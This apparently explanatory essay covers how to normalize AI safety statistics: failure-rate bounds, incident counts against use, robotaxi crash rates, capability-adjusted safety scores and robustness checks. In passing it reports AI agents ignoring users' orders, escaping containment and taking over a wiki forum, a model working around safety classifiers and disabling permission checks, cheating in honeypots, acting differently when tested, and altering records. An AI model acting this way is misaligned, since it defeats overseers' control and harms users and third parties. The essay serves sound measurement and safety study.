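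Dividing by an observed failure rate of zero makes any improvement look infinite, so it is more sensible to divide by an upper limit from the rule of three. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard cybersecurity problems and planted a forbidden shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. If Astra had 300 independent trials, the upper limit on its rate would be 3/300, or 1%, and the data would support a fall of at least about 55-fold.

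The rule holds only if the trials are independent. Running 30 prompts 100 times each gives 3,000 responses, but they provide little evidence about a 31st prompt, so the upper limit for new prompts may be closer to 10% than to 0.1%. If the judge catches only half of all failures, the upper limit doubles to 6 / n.

The rule accounts for chance within a test, but not for differences between the test and real use. OpenAI cautions that Astra's zero comes from only two planted targets in unusually difficult challenges, and that this result provides limited evidence about other tasks. A model may also behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested, and more trials of the same kind would not reveal this.

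## Setting real-world incidents against use

The designer of a safety test decides how many attempts a model gets. In real use, often nobody counts the attempts, so claims about harm from AI tend to rest on raw counts of incidents. Four things determine such a count:

recorded incidents = exposure × hazard × detection × reporting

Exposure is the amount of use during which a failure could happen, measured in units such as tasks, messages or miles. Hazard is the number of failures per unit of exposure. Detection is the share of failures that someone notices, and reporting is the share of noticed failures that reach the public record.

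In this invented example, a new rule makes a company publish half of the agent failures it detects, instead of a tenth.

| | Before the rule | Rule only | Rule, more use and safer agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (exposure) | 1 million | 1 million | 3 million |
| Failures per million tasks (hazard) | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Failures | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Failures detected (40%) | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Cases published | 4 | 20 | 30 |

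The rule alone multiplies the published cases by five. In the last column, each task is half as risky as before, yet the public sees more than seven times as many cases. Real rules such as California's SB 53 could have this effect. The law, which requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, took effect in January 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford’s 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*.

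### What the incident counts can show

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. It recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 3 Responsible AI* (2026). That is a rise of 55%. Incidents per unit of use rose by about 20% if AI use grew by 30% over the same year, but fell by about 22% if use doubled. ComplexDiscovery reports that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, but that figure doesn't measure how much people use it or for what.

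The database's counts for past years are also still being updated, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). A fair comparison would use counts taken equally long after each year ended, such as the 2024 total as of early 2025 and the 2025 total as of early 2026.

How incidents are collected matters even more. The OECD's monitor uses a broader, automated search. AI News reports that the monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Switching from the database to the monitor at the end of 2025 would make monthly incidents appear to rise 14-fold.

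One study found nearly 700 cases of AI agents acting against their users' orders, with a fivefold rise between October 2025 and March 2026, according to TBS Graduates' *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions*. The cases came from posts on X, so the study tried to allow for changes in reporting. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* adds that the cases increased faster than general discussion of AI misbehavior, which makes it less likely that people were merely talking about the subject more. But the comparison doesn't allow for growth in the number of agents in use, so the risk per task could have risen, stayed level or fallen.

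#### OpenAI's 19 cases

By October 16, 2026, according to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The published rate would be 19 per million tasks if those agents had completed 1 million tasks in the period, but 0.19 per million if they had completed 100 million. Even if the number of tasks were known, a count of 19 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 30 from chance alone, so a later count of 25 would be weak evidence of a change.

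The incidents may be concentrated in May and June because the models of those months were worse, because OpenAI ran more agents, or because its staff searched the logs from that period more thoroughly. Monthly task counts would help test the second explanation, and the share of each month's logs that staff searched would help test the third.

The list of 19 cases is also incomplete. OpenAI left out its agents' takeover of a German wiki forum because, it said, the incident was similar to cases it had already shared (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that outside researchers found more affected sites. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* relies mostly on public reports and acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe cases.

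It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to the German forum, which could count as one incident or as thousands. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) groups breaches at several companies, including Hugging Face and Modal, under a single entry. A trend is meaningful only if the same grouping rule applies throughout.

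### A small share of a very large number

Companies with many users can publish rates instead of counts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the shares of ChatGPT users who show signs of a mental-health crisis. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted those shares into numbers of people, using a figure of roughly 800 million weekly users.

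| Possible signs of | Share of messages | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.05% | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.03% | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

For psychosis or mania, the same estimate can appear as 1 message in 10,000, 1 user in about 1,400 or more than half a million people. (The two suicide shares differ in definition as well as denominator, because the message figure also includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs.)

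Rates per message and per user can also show different trends. Suppose 1,000 people send 20 messages each in a week, and 2 messages from one person show signs of a crisis. That is 0.01% of messages and 0.1% of users. If everyone then sends twice as many messages, and none of the extra ones show signs of a crisis, the rate per message halves while the rate per user stays the same.

A weekly share doesn't determine a yearly one. If the same 560,000 people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly total would also be 560,000. If they were different people each week, it would be about 29 million.

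As with the judges in safety tests, false alarms matter most when real cases are rare. If OpenAI's detector catches 80% of the users who show signs of psychosis or mania but wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else, a measured share of 0.07% implies a true share of about 0.0125%. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly affect its figures and that later figures may not be comparable with these.

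People have mental-health crises whether or not they use ChatGPT, so none of these shares measures harm it caused. The flagged conversations are better seen as the denominator for the rate of bad responses to people in distress. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 made such responses 65% less frequent in difficult mental-health conversations. If the number of those conversations grew 2.9-fold, there would be as many bad responses as before. OpenAI gave the percentage fall for real traffic but not the rates, so outsiders can't tell whether bad responses fell from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

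### Why miles alone aren't enough

Driving automation has a natural measure of exposure, the mile, but miles differ in risk. Suppose people and an automated system both crash once per million motorway miles and four times per million city miles. The overall rate is

overall rate = motorway share × motorway rate + city share × city rate

If the system does 90% of its driving on motorways, it crashes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times per million miles. People who split their driving equally between the two kinds of road crash 2.5 times. The system looks 48% safer, although it is no safer on either.

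Tesla's figures for Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while a person supervises, have this problem. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) compared Tesla's crash rates with Autopilot on and with only safety features such as automatic braking. From mid-2018 to early 2021, the rate with Autopilot was 43% lower on average. But 93% of Autopilot miles were on freeways, compared with 30% of miles with only the safety features.

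Goodall adjusted both rates to the national mix of 28% freeway and 72% other roads, using a study in which drivers crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off the freeway. For early 2021, the adjustment to Autopilot's rate was

23.9 × (0.28 + 0.72 × 2.01) / (0.93 + 0.07 × 2.01) = 38.6 crashes per 100 million miles

The comparison rate barely changed, from 48.8 to 49.5. Averaged over all quarters, Autopilot's advantage shrank from 43% to 10%.

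That 10% depends heavily on the ratio of 2.01, which comes from serious and police-reportable crashes. The table repeats the calculation with other kinds of crash from the same driving study.

| Crashes used for the ratio | Rate off the freeway ÷ rate on it | Autopilot's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | – | 43% |
| Airbag crashes | 0.90 | 47% |
| Severe crashes | 1.83 | 15% |
| Severe and police-reportable crashes | 2.01 | 10% |

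Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or other active restraint deploys. Goodall considered the last row the closest available match to that definition. The airbag row may seem closer, but it rests on only about nine crashes. If the true ratio were above about 2.3, Autopilot's advantage would disappear. The freeway shares are also uncertain because they come from 28 cars driven largely around Boston. The adjustment is good evidence that road type explains much of the original gap, but it can't establish how much safety Autopilot adds.

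Goodall also adjusted for age, because few Tesla owners are under 25, the age group that crashes most. With the national mix of ages, the crash rates would be about 11% higher. The adjustment matters for comparisons with the general public, but not for the comparison between the two ways of driving a Tesla, because Goodall assumed the same owners for both.

#### When the baseline changes

*A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) found that Tesla revised its past figures in January 2023, merging two comparison groups, driving with and without active safety features, into one category, "not using Autopilot technology". For early 2021, Autopilot's crash rate was 51% below the old rate for driving with active safety features, and after the revision it was 79% below the merged rate.

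Most of that change came from the baseline, which rose from 48.8 to 101.6 crashes per 100 million miles, while Autopilot's rate fell from 23.9 to 21.6. The merged rate should lie between the two rates it combines, but in 8 of 11 quarters it was higher than both. Tesla said it had removed duplicates and events that didn't meet its definition of a crash. Goodall suspects that some crashes with safety features on are missing, but couldn't confirm this without separate counts of crashes and miles.

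### Robotaxis: from worse than people to much better

Waymo, a driverless taxi company, publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate its crash rate. Crash counts alone mislead because they don't account for changes in mileage. According to Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, who work on such comparisons for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Waymo's driverless cars had 16 crashes serious enough for a possible police report in 2023 and 47 in 2024. But their mileage grew from 9.1 million to 40.0 million, so the rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 crashes per million miles.

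Federal rules required robotaxi companies to report even trivial contact, whereas human drivers often don't report their crashes. To make the two comparable, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (*Rise of the machines*, 2026) read the description of each robotaxi incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. The table shows the effect of this filter over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The human crash rate is 4.06 per million miles.

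| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported crashes on public roads | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Clearly or possibly police-reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Clearly police-reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row compares Waymo's scratches with crashes that people reported to the police, so it isn't a fair comparison. Teoh and colleagues use the second row, which is more cautious than the third, but acknowledge that the judgments are subjective. In June 2025, the federal regulator raised its reporting threshold closer to the police standard. Teoh and colleagues expect this to cut the number of records drastically, so a chart of raw reports could show a steep fall with no change in safety.

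#### Matching the place

Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than its human benchmark. IIHS's older data show a similar reduction in injury crashes, 81%. The city figures, in injury crashes per million miles, show that this agreement is partly a coincidence.

| | IIHS: Waymo | IIHS: people | Reduction | Waymo's data: Waymo | Waymo's data: people | Reduction |
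|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.25 | 1.33 | 81% | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.39 | 1.73 | 77% | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |

The human crash rate for San Francisco is more than five times as high in Waymo's data as in IIHS's. Waymo assumes that people don't report 32% of injury crashes, so it multiplies the reported rate by 1 / 0.68, or 1.47. It also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and risky. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and didn't adjust for unreported crashes.

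Waymo's approach is better in principle, because a taxi in the city center replaces other driving in the city center. But its result depends more on a model of local risk, which Waymo's own researchers chose. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* makes the fair counterpoint that Waymo publishes the data others would need to check the result. Waymo's benchmark still can't adjust for time of day, since nobody publishes human mileage by hour.

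#### Matching the crash type

Waymo's advantage also varies by type of crash. Its data show 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, 93% fewer with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. IIHS found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles hit them from behind only 40% less often, a reduction that could be due to chance.

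When a company doesn't publish its mileage, researchers can't calculate its crash rate and can only study its mix of crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares these mixes across all companies that file federal reports, and states that they can't be used to infer crash rates. Rear-end crashes make up about 17% of injury crashes in Waymo's human benchmark and 48% of Waymo's own. Waymo's rate of these crashes is about half the human rate, but someone who saw only the shares might conclude that Waymo had a problem with rear-end crashes.

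#### Which drivers, and which unit?

Critics argue that the average driver is too low a bar because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating this average doesn't make a car "safe", but defend the average as a measure of how people really drive. Changing the cars in the baseline makes little difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer insurance claims for bodily injury than all drivers, and 90% fewer than people in the newest cars.

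Professional drivers may be a harder comparison. A July 2026 report put Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars. According to Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*, this figure rested on 3 Waymo crashes nationwide and 16 taxi and ride-hailing crashes in New York. The researchers have since retracted the comparison because of discrepancies in the city's data and definitions. Even with perfect data, a count of 3 is compatible with an expected number anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8, so Waymo's rate could have been well below the professionals' or several times as high. The comparison is still worth making, but Waymo says no suitable public data on professional drivers exists.

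Deaths are rarer still, and at the national average, 271 million miles would involve only about three. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman estimates that Waymo will need to drive a billion miles before anyone can judge its fatality rate.

A mismatch of units can reverse a result even when the data are good. In 2022, police in the United States recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the second figure is the correct one to compare it with. A fleet with 2.5 crashed vehicles per million miles would look 32% worse than human drivers by the first figure and 24% better by the second.

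Robotaxis sometimes drive empty, which also complicates injury rates. In about half of the 64 Waymo crashes that IIHS studied, nobody was in the car, so fewer people could get hurt. The benefit per mile is real, but it would be smaller if measured per passenger trip, and empty cars add traffic.

### What AI developers would have to publish

In the United States, companies must report robotaxi crashes but not mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) notes that only Waymo shares its mileage voluntarily. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage every month, broken down by place and by whether a person was supervising. The industry's association has proposed a national data repository, but legislation has stalled.

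Most of what IIHS asks for has a counterpart in other uses of AI.

| Driving data | Counterpart for chatbots and agents |
|---|---|
| Miles each month | Messages, tasks or hours of agent work each month, by model |
| Place | Type of task, and whether the agent can reach the internet, spend money or change files |
| Driverless or supervised | Whether a person approves the agent's actions |
| One record per crash | One record per incident, with a stated rule for grouping related events |
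| Standard injury scale | A shared scale of severity |

OpenAI's mental-health figures already give rates per message and per user, but not the total number of messages. METR grades the severity of agent incidents on four levels. After the wiki incident, OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for when and how to share misalignment incidents. Such standards would make incident counts more consistent, but calculating a rate would still require the number of tasks.

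AI developers would also have to publish how much of that work they monitor. Suppose two companies' agents each complete 10 million tasks. The first company monitors a random fifth of them and finds 10 incidents, while the second monitors all of them and finds 25. Per completed task, the second company's incident rate looks 2.5 times as high. But per million monitored tasks, the first company has 5 incidents and the second has 2.5, so if their monitoring is equally good, the second company's agents have half the incident rate.

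## Judging safety gains against capability gains

Changing what a new model is compared with can reverse a company's claim that the model is safer. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that had become steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot traced this improvement to security material in the training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

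Moonshot measured the effect with its own hacking test, built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has to make the program run code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives three scores for comparison.

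| Compared with | Score | Kimi K3.1 Pro's difference |
|---|---|---|
| A version trained without the removal | 90.5% | 9.5 points lower |
| DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 4.7 points lower |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous release | 33.3% | 47.7 points higher |

The comparison with the unfiltered version shows that the removal undid about a sixth of the rise since K3 in percentage points, or about a quarter in log-odds. The comparison with K3 shows that Moonshot's open models still became much more dangerous. The comparison with DeepSeek's model suggests that attackers gained little they couldn't already download, although someone with both models might solve more tasks than with either alone.

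Moonshot prefers a fourth baseline, closed models that have been public for at least three months. It doesn't want open models to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and says K3.1 Pro is still behind these closed models. But the baseline rises as closed models improve, so a developer that always stayed three months behind could meet this standard every year while its models' hacking ability rose as fast as everyone else's. Outsiders also can't check Moonshot's claim, because it rests on an internal test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports British and American government tests of the previous model, and similar tests of K3.1 Pro would provide an independent comparison.

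Judging whether K3.1 Pro is safer than expected for a model of its ability requires knowing how safety scores usually change as capability rises. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a rise from 55.95% for K3 to 61.2% for K3.1 Pro on an internal test of long coding tasks. That is far less than the rise in hacking, so hacking may have grown faster than coding ability in general, but points on two different tests aren't comparable.

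### How much of a safety score is capability?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured this for a range of safety benchmarks. The title means presenting capability improvements as safety progress. Their method has four steps.

1. Collect the scores of many models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The main analysis used 26 chat models.
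2. Put the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each benchmark's average and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives a value z for each score.
3. Combine the values into one capability score, w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂. A standard technique, principal component analysis, chooses the weights w that spread the models out as much as possible. This single number captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models.
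4. Rank the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. Because the last step uses only rankings, stretching or squeezing either final score wouldn't change the result. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation is hard to distinguish from another capability test. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low.

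| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33% |
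| GCG attacks | Resists automatically generated attack text | −28% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86% |

About half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. A developer can expect a better TruthfulQA score just from training a larger model, so the improvement is weak evidence of separate progress in safety. On WMDP, more capable models usually score worse because they know more that could help an attacker, so a model that does better than others of equal capability has probably benefited from deliberate work, such as Moonshot's removal of training data.

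Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, can look very different depending on how it is measured. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, while another is right 95% of the time and always reports 95%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their average squared errors, a simple form of the Brier score, are 0.24 and 0.0475. The second model looks five times better calibrated only because it is right more often. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between the Brier score and accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that isolates calibration error.

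The study is better at distinguishing high correlations from low ones than low ones from zero. With 26 models, the −28% correlation for GCG attacks has a 95% range of roughly −60% to +12%, and the true range is wider because some of the models are related. The correlations also depend on which models are included. The set ran from a tiny Qwen model to Mixtral 8x22B, and a study of only today's frontier models would cover a narrower range of capability, which usually weakens correlations. Ren and colleagues suggest that some older tests of resistance to misleading inputs measured something distinct from capability in earlier models but now track it. They recommend rechecking the correlations as training methods change.

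### Holding capability fixed

A correlation doesn't show how much of a particular safety gain comes from capability. A regression can estimate this:

safety score = a + b × capability + c × generation

Here generation is 0 for old models and 1 for new ones, b is the usual change in safety per point of capability, and c is the change in safety between generations after adjusting for capability. The table shows six invented models with two possible sets of safety scores.

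| Model | Capability | Safety, example 1 | Safety, example 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, small | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Old, medium | 50 | 65 | 65 |
| Old, large | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| New, small | 60 | 70 | 66 |
| New, medium | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| New, large | 80 | 80 | 76 |
| Average gain, old to new | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Capability-adjusted change (c) | – | 0 | −4 |

Within each generation, each extra point of capability comes with half a point of safety, so b is 0.5. The average capability gain of 20 points therefore predicts a safety gain of 10 points. In example 1, this explains the whole improvement. In example 2, safety rose by 6 points instead of the predicted 10, so the new models are less safe than old models of equal capability would have been.

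The adjustment is easy to check here because an old and a new model both have a capability of 60. At the frontier, every new model may be more capable than every old one, and the result depends on an assumed value of b. If b were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the adjusted change in example 2 would be +2. Random error in the capability scores also tends to flatten the fitted line, so the adjustment removes too little of capability's effect.

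Recent Claude models show that b isn't obvious. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was better aligned than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures but worse than the more capable Opus and Mythos models, which suggests that alignment scores rise with capability. But Mythos 5 did slightly worse than the earlier Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, reports slightly more misaligned behavior than for Opus 5.

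### Does it matter where a gain came from?

The main objection to adjusting safety scores for capability is that users benefit from a safety gain even when greater capability produced it. On Moonshot's test of deliberately difficult prompts, the share of false claims fell from 23.4% for K3 to 8.3% for K3.1 Pro. Even if that drop came entirely from greater general ability, someone asking such questions would read about a third as many false claims, yet an adjusted score could show no progress. Capability is one of the causes of the improvement, so holding it fixed removes part of the effect that the user cares about.

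Ren and colleagues are mostly concerned with where safety researchers should spend their effort. If larger models will solve a problem anyway, researchers may do more good by working on problems that will persist. Ren and colleagues also point out that greater capability can make a model both more truthful and more useful to an attacker, so a better truthfulness score doesn't mean that overall risk has fallen.

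Some policy goals also depend on the relative pace of safety and capability. Anthropic argues that alignment and security must mature faster than capabilities advance. A falling failure rate isn't enough to show that they are doing so, and a capability-adjusted score can show it only if someone first decides how much safety each increase in capability requires.

The objection is right about a user's risk, which the unadjusted failure rate measures better, but adjusted scores are better for deciding how much credit safety work deserves. Anyone who counts the safety gains that capability brings should also count the dangers it brings. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that means counting both the drop in false claims and the rise in hacking success from 33.3% to 81%.

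### When each failure does more harm

A steady failure rate can hide growing harm if people give more capable models weightier tasks. The expected harm is

expected harm = sum over task types of (number of tasks × failure rate × average harm per failure)

In this invented example, a company's AI agent fails on 1% of tasks of every type in both years.

| Type of task | Cost of one failure | Tasks in year 1 | Tasks in year 2 |
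|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting text | $20 | 950 | 600 |
| Editing code | $500 | 50 | 350 |
| Changing a live system | $20,000 | 0 | 50 |
| Expected loss | – | $440 | $11,870 |

The failure rate and the number of tasks stay the same, but the expected loss rises 27-fold. Even if the failure rate fell to 0.1% in year 2, the company would expect to lose 2.7 times as much as in year 1. Severity weights are a normalization choice too. If a failure on a live system cost $2,000 instead of $20,000, the loss at a 1% failure rate would rise only 6.5-fold.

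*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report on a biology trial in which teams of experts planned demanding projects with AI help. Graders estimated that the work of teams using Claude Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for teams using Claude Opus 5.5. If safeguards failed equally often on both models, each failure on Mythos 5.2 could save a misuser almost twice as much work. That doesn't make each failure twice as dangerous, since no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

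The Mythos 5.1 card shows that measured behavior can improve while judged risk rises. Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 in an automated audit of misaligned behavior, yet Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the higher rating to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity tests, so the change isn't evidence that failures became more severe.

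Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 also caught the model working around safety classifiers or starting other agents with permission checks turned off in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A rate per completion weights every case equally, so a workaround that saved a user a click would count as much as one that exposed a company's data. Anthropic says the workarounds it found were aimed at finishing the user's task.

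Like incident counts, the measured rate depends on how many cases monitoring catches. Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at completing hidden side tasks undetected, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

### Models that recognize tests

A model can also look safer because it behaves differently when it recognizes a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 in a honeypot, a test environment with a tempting way to cheat. Some runs began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior.

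| Share of runs with cheating | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Fall from 5.1 to 5.2 | 40% | 87% |

The newer model cheated less in both cases, but its improvement looks more than twice as large when the prompt mentions the measurement. peralice chose this line because it had produced the most telling change in earlier experiments, but calls the work very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task with a flawed scoring system. peralice thinks Fable 5.2 exploits weak scoring about as often as Claude Opus 5.5, even though Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often across peralice's honeypots.

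The size of the distortion depends on how often a model recognizes tests and how much this changes its behavior:

measured failure rate = a × rate when it recognizes a test + (1 − a) × rate when it doesn't

Here *a* is the share of tests the model recognizes as tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports a related figure. Investigators who examined Anthropic's models internally judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5.

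Suppose a model fails 2% of the time when it recognizes a test and 10% when it doesn't. If the share of tests it recognizes rises from 32% to 43%, the measured failure rate falls from 7.4% to 6.6%, although the model behaves no better in either situation. The rise in awareness alone would explain a relative drop of about 12% in the failure rate, but not a halving. The true effect is unknown because, as cheema complains, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behavior.

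Recognizing a test can even make a model look worse. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* contrasts two findings. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that a model took fewer covert actions when it reasoned about being evaluated. In 2026, Google DeepMind researchers found that Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted an artificial scenario as a puzzle to solve. Analysts therefore can't correct a safety trend by assuming that every model behaves better when it recognizes a test.

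Developers sometimes drop a test once models recognize it, which leaves a gap in the trend. Anthropic didn't publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios designed to elicit blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model often said it was being tested and Anthropic didn't trust that it would behave the same way in a real situation (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but newer case studies on its alignment blog describe agents altering records and hiding code changes.

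## Checking whether a trend survives other choices

A claim about a trend usually rests on several normalization choices. Two scales, three start dates, two sets of models and two curves give 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 ways to analyze the same scores. If a company publishes only one of these analyses, readers can't tell whether the other 23 lead to the same conclusion. A robustness check repeats the analysis under another reasonable choice to see whether the conclusion holds.

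### A procedure in four steps

1. Write down the claim and what it is for.
2. Before seeing any results, list the defensible options for each choice.
3. Recompute the answer under every combination that makes sense.
4. Report the full spread of answers and the choice that moves the answer most.

It helps to state the purpose of the analysis first, because the purpose settles some of the choices. Forecasting next year's best models requires data on record-setting models, while planning a company's budget requires data on the models it can afford. It also helps to list the choices before seeing the results, because an analyst who already knows that starting in 2024 gives a faster trend will easily think of reasons to start in 2024.

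*Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) recalculates the doubling time of METR's time horizons for 18 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, using two curves and three ways of summarizing each model's results. One curve is METR's logistic curve, and the other is an isotonic curve, which assumes only that success never becomes more likely as tasks get longer.

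| Summary of each model's results | Doubling time, logistic curve | Doubling time, isotonic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 121 days | 130 days |
| 80% horizon | 121 days | 111 days |
| Geometric mean over the whole curve | 128 days | 130 days |

All six analyses support the claim that horizons doubled about every four months. No single choice dominates, since switching to the isotonic curve lengthens one doubling time by 9 days and shortens another by 10. Claims about smaller differences are less secure because the six results range from 3.6 to 4.3 months, and METR's published doubling times for November and January 2026 were also 3.6 and 4.3 months. Anyone comparing two such figures should check that the same method produced both.

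### Multiverse and specification-curve analysis

Psychologists call this procedure a multiverse analysis. Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, demonstrated it on two published studies of whether fertility affects women's religious and political attitudes. In the first study, the original researchers had reported that the effect on religiosity differed between single women and women in relationships. Their p-value was 0.012, below the conventional 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

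To get that result, the researchers had to make five choices about their data. Steegen et al. collected alternatives for each, mostly from the same research group's other papers. There were five definitions of the fertile days in a menstrual cycle, two ways to predict a woman's next period, three definitions of "single" and, for deciding whom to exclude, three rules about cycle length and two about how sure women were of their period dates. That makes 180 combinations, of which 60 were inconsistent. Only 7 of the remaining 120 gave a significant result.

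The second study had a larger sample, and about half of its 210 combinations gave a significant effect on social attitudes. A grid of all the results showed that the effect was significant when women who were "dating or involved with only one partner" counted as single, but not when they counted as being in a relationship. A clearer question would have removed this ambiguity and cut the number of combinations to 70.

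A multiverse analysis can therefore show researchers which measurements to improve. For METR's time horizons, that could mean timing more people on long tasks instead of fitting more curves. In January 2026, METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more.

Some researchers commit to a single analysis before collecting data, which stops them from choosing the one with the most convenient result. Steegen et al. point out that this doesn't replace a multiverse analysis, because readers still see only one result and can't tell how much it depends on arbitrary choices.

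Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) describe a closely related method in *Specification curve analysis*. The analyst sorts all the estimates from smallest to largest and plots them as a curve, with a grid underneath that marks the choices behind each one. If all the fastest trends start in 2024, a reader can see that immediately.

FORRT's *Specification Curve Analysis* notes that the method also differs from multiverse analysis by using statistical tests to interpret the results. Counting how many analyses agree isn't enough, because they all use the same data and so aren't independent evidence. The analyst can instead create many versions of the data that contain no real effect, run every analysis on each version, and see how often the whole set of results looks as strong as the original.

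### Poor choices should not count equally

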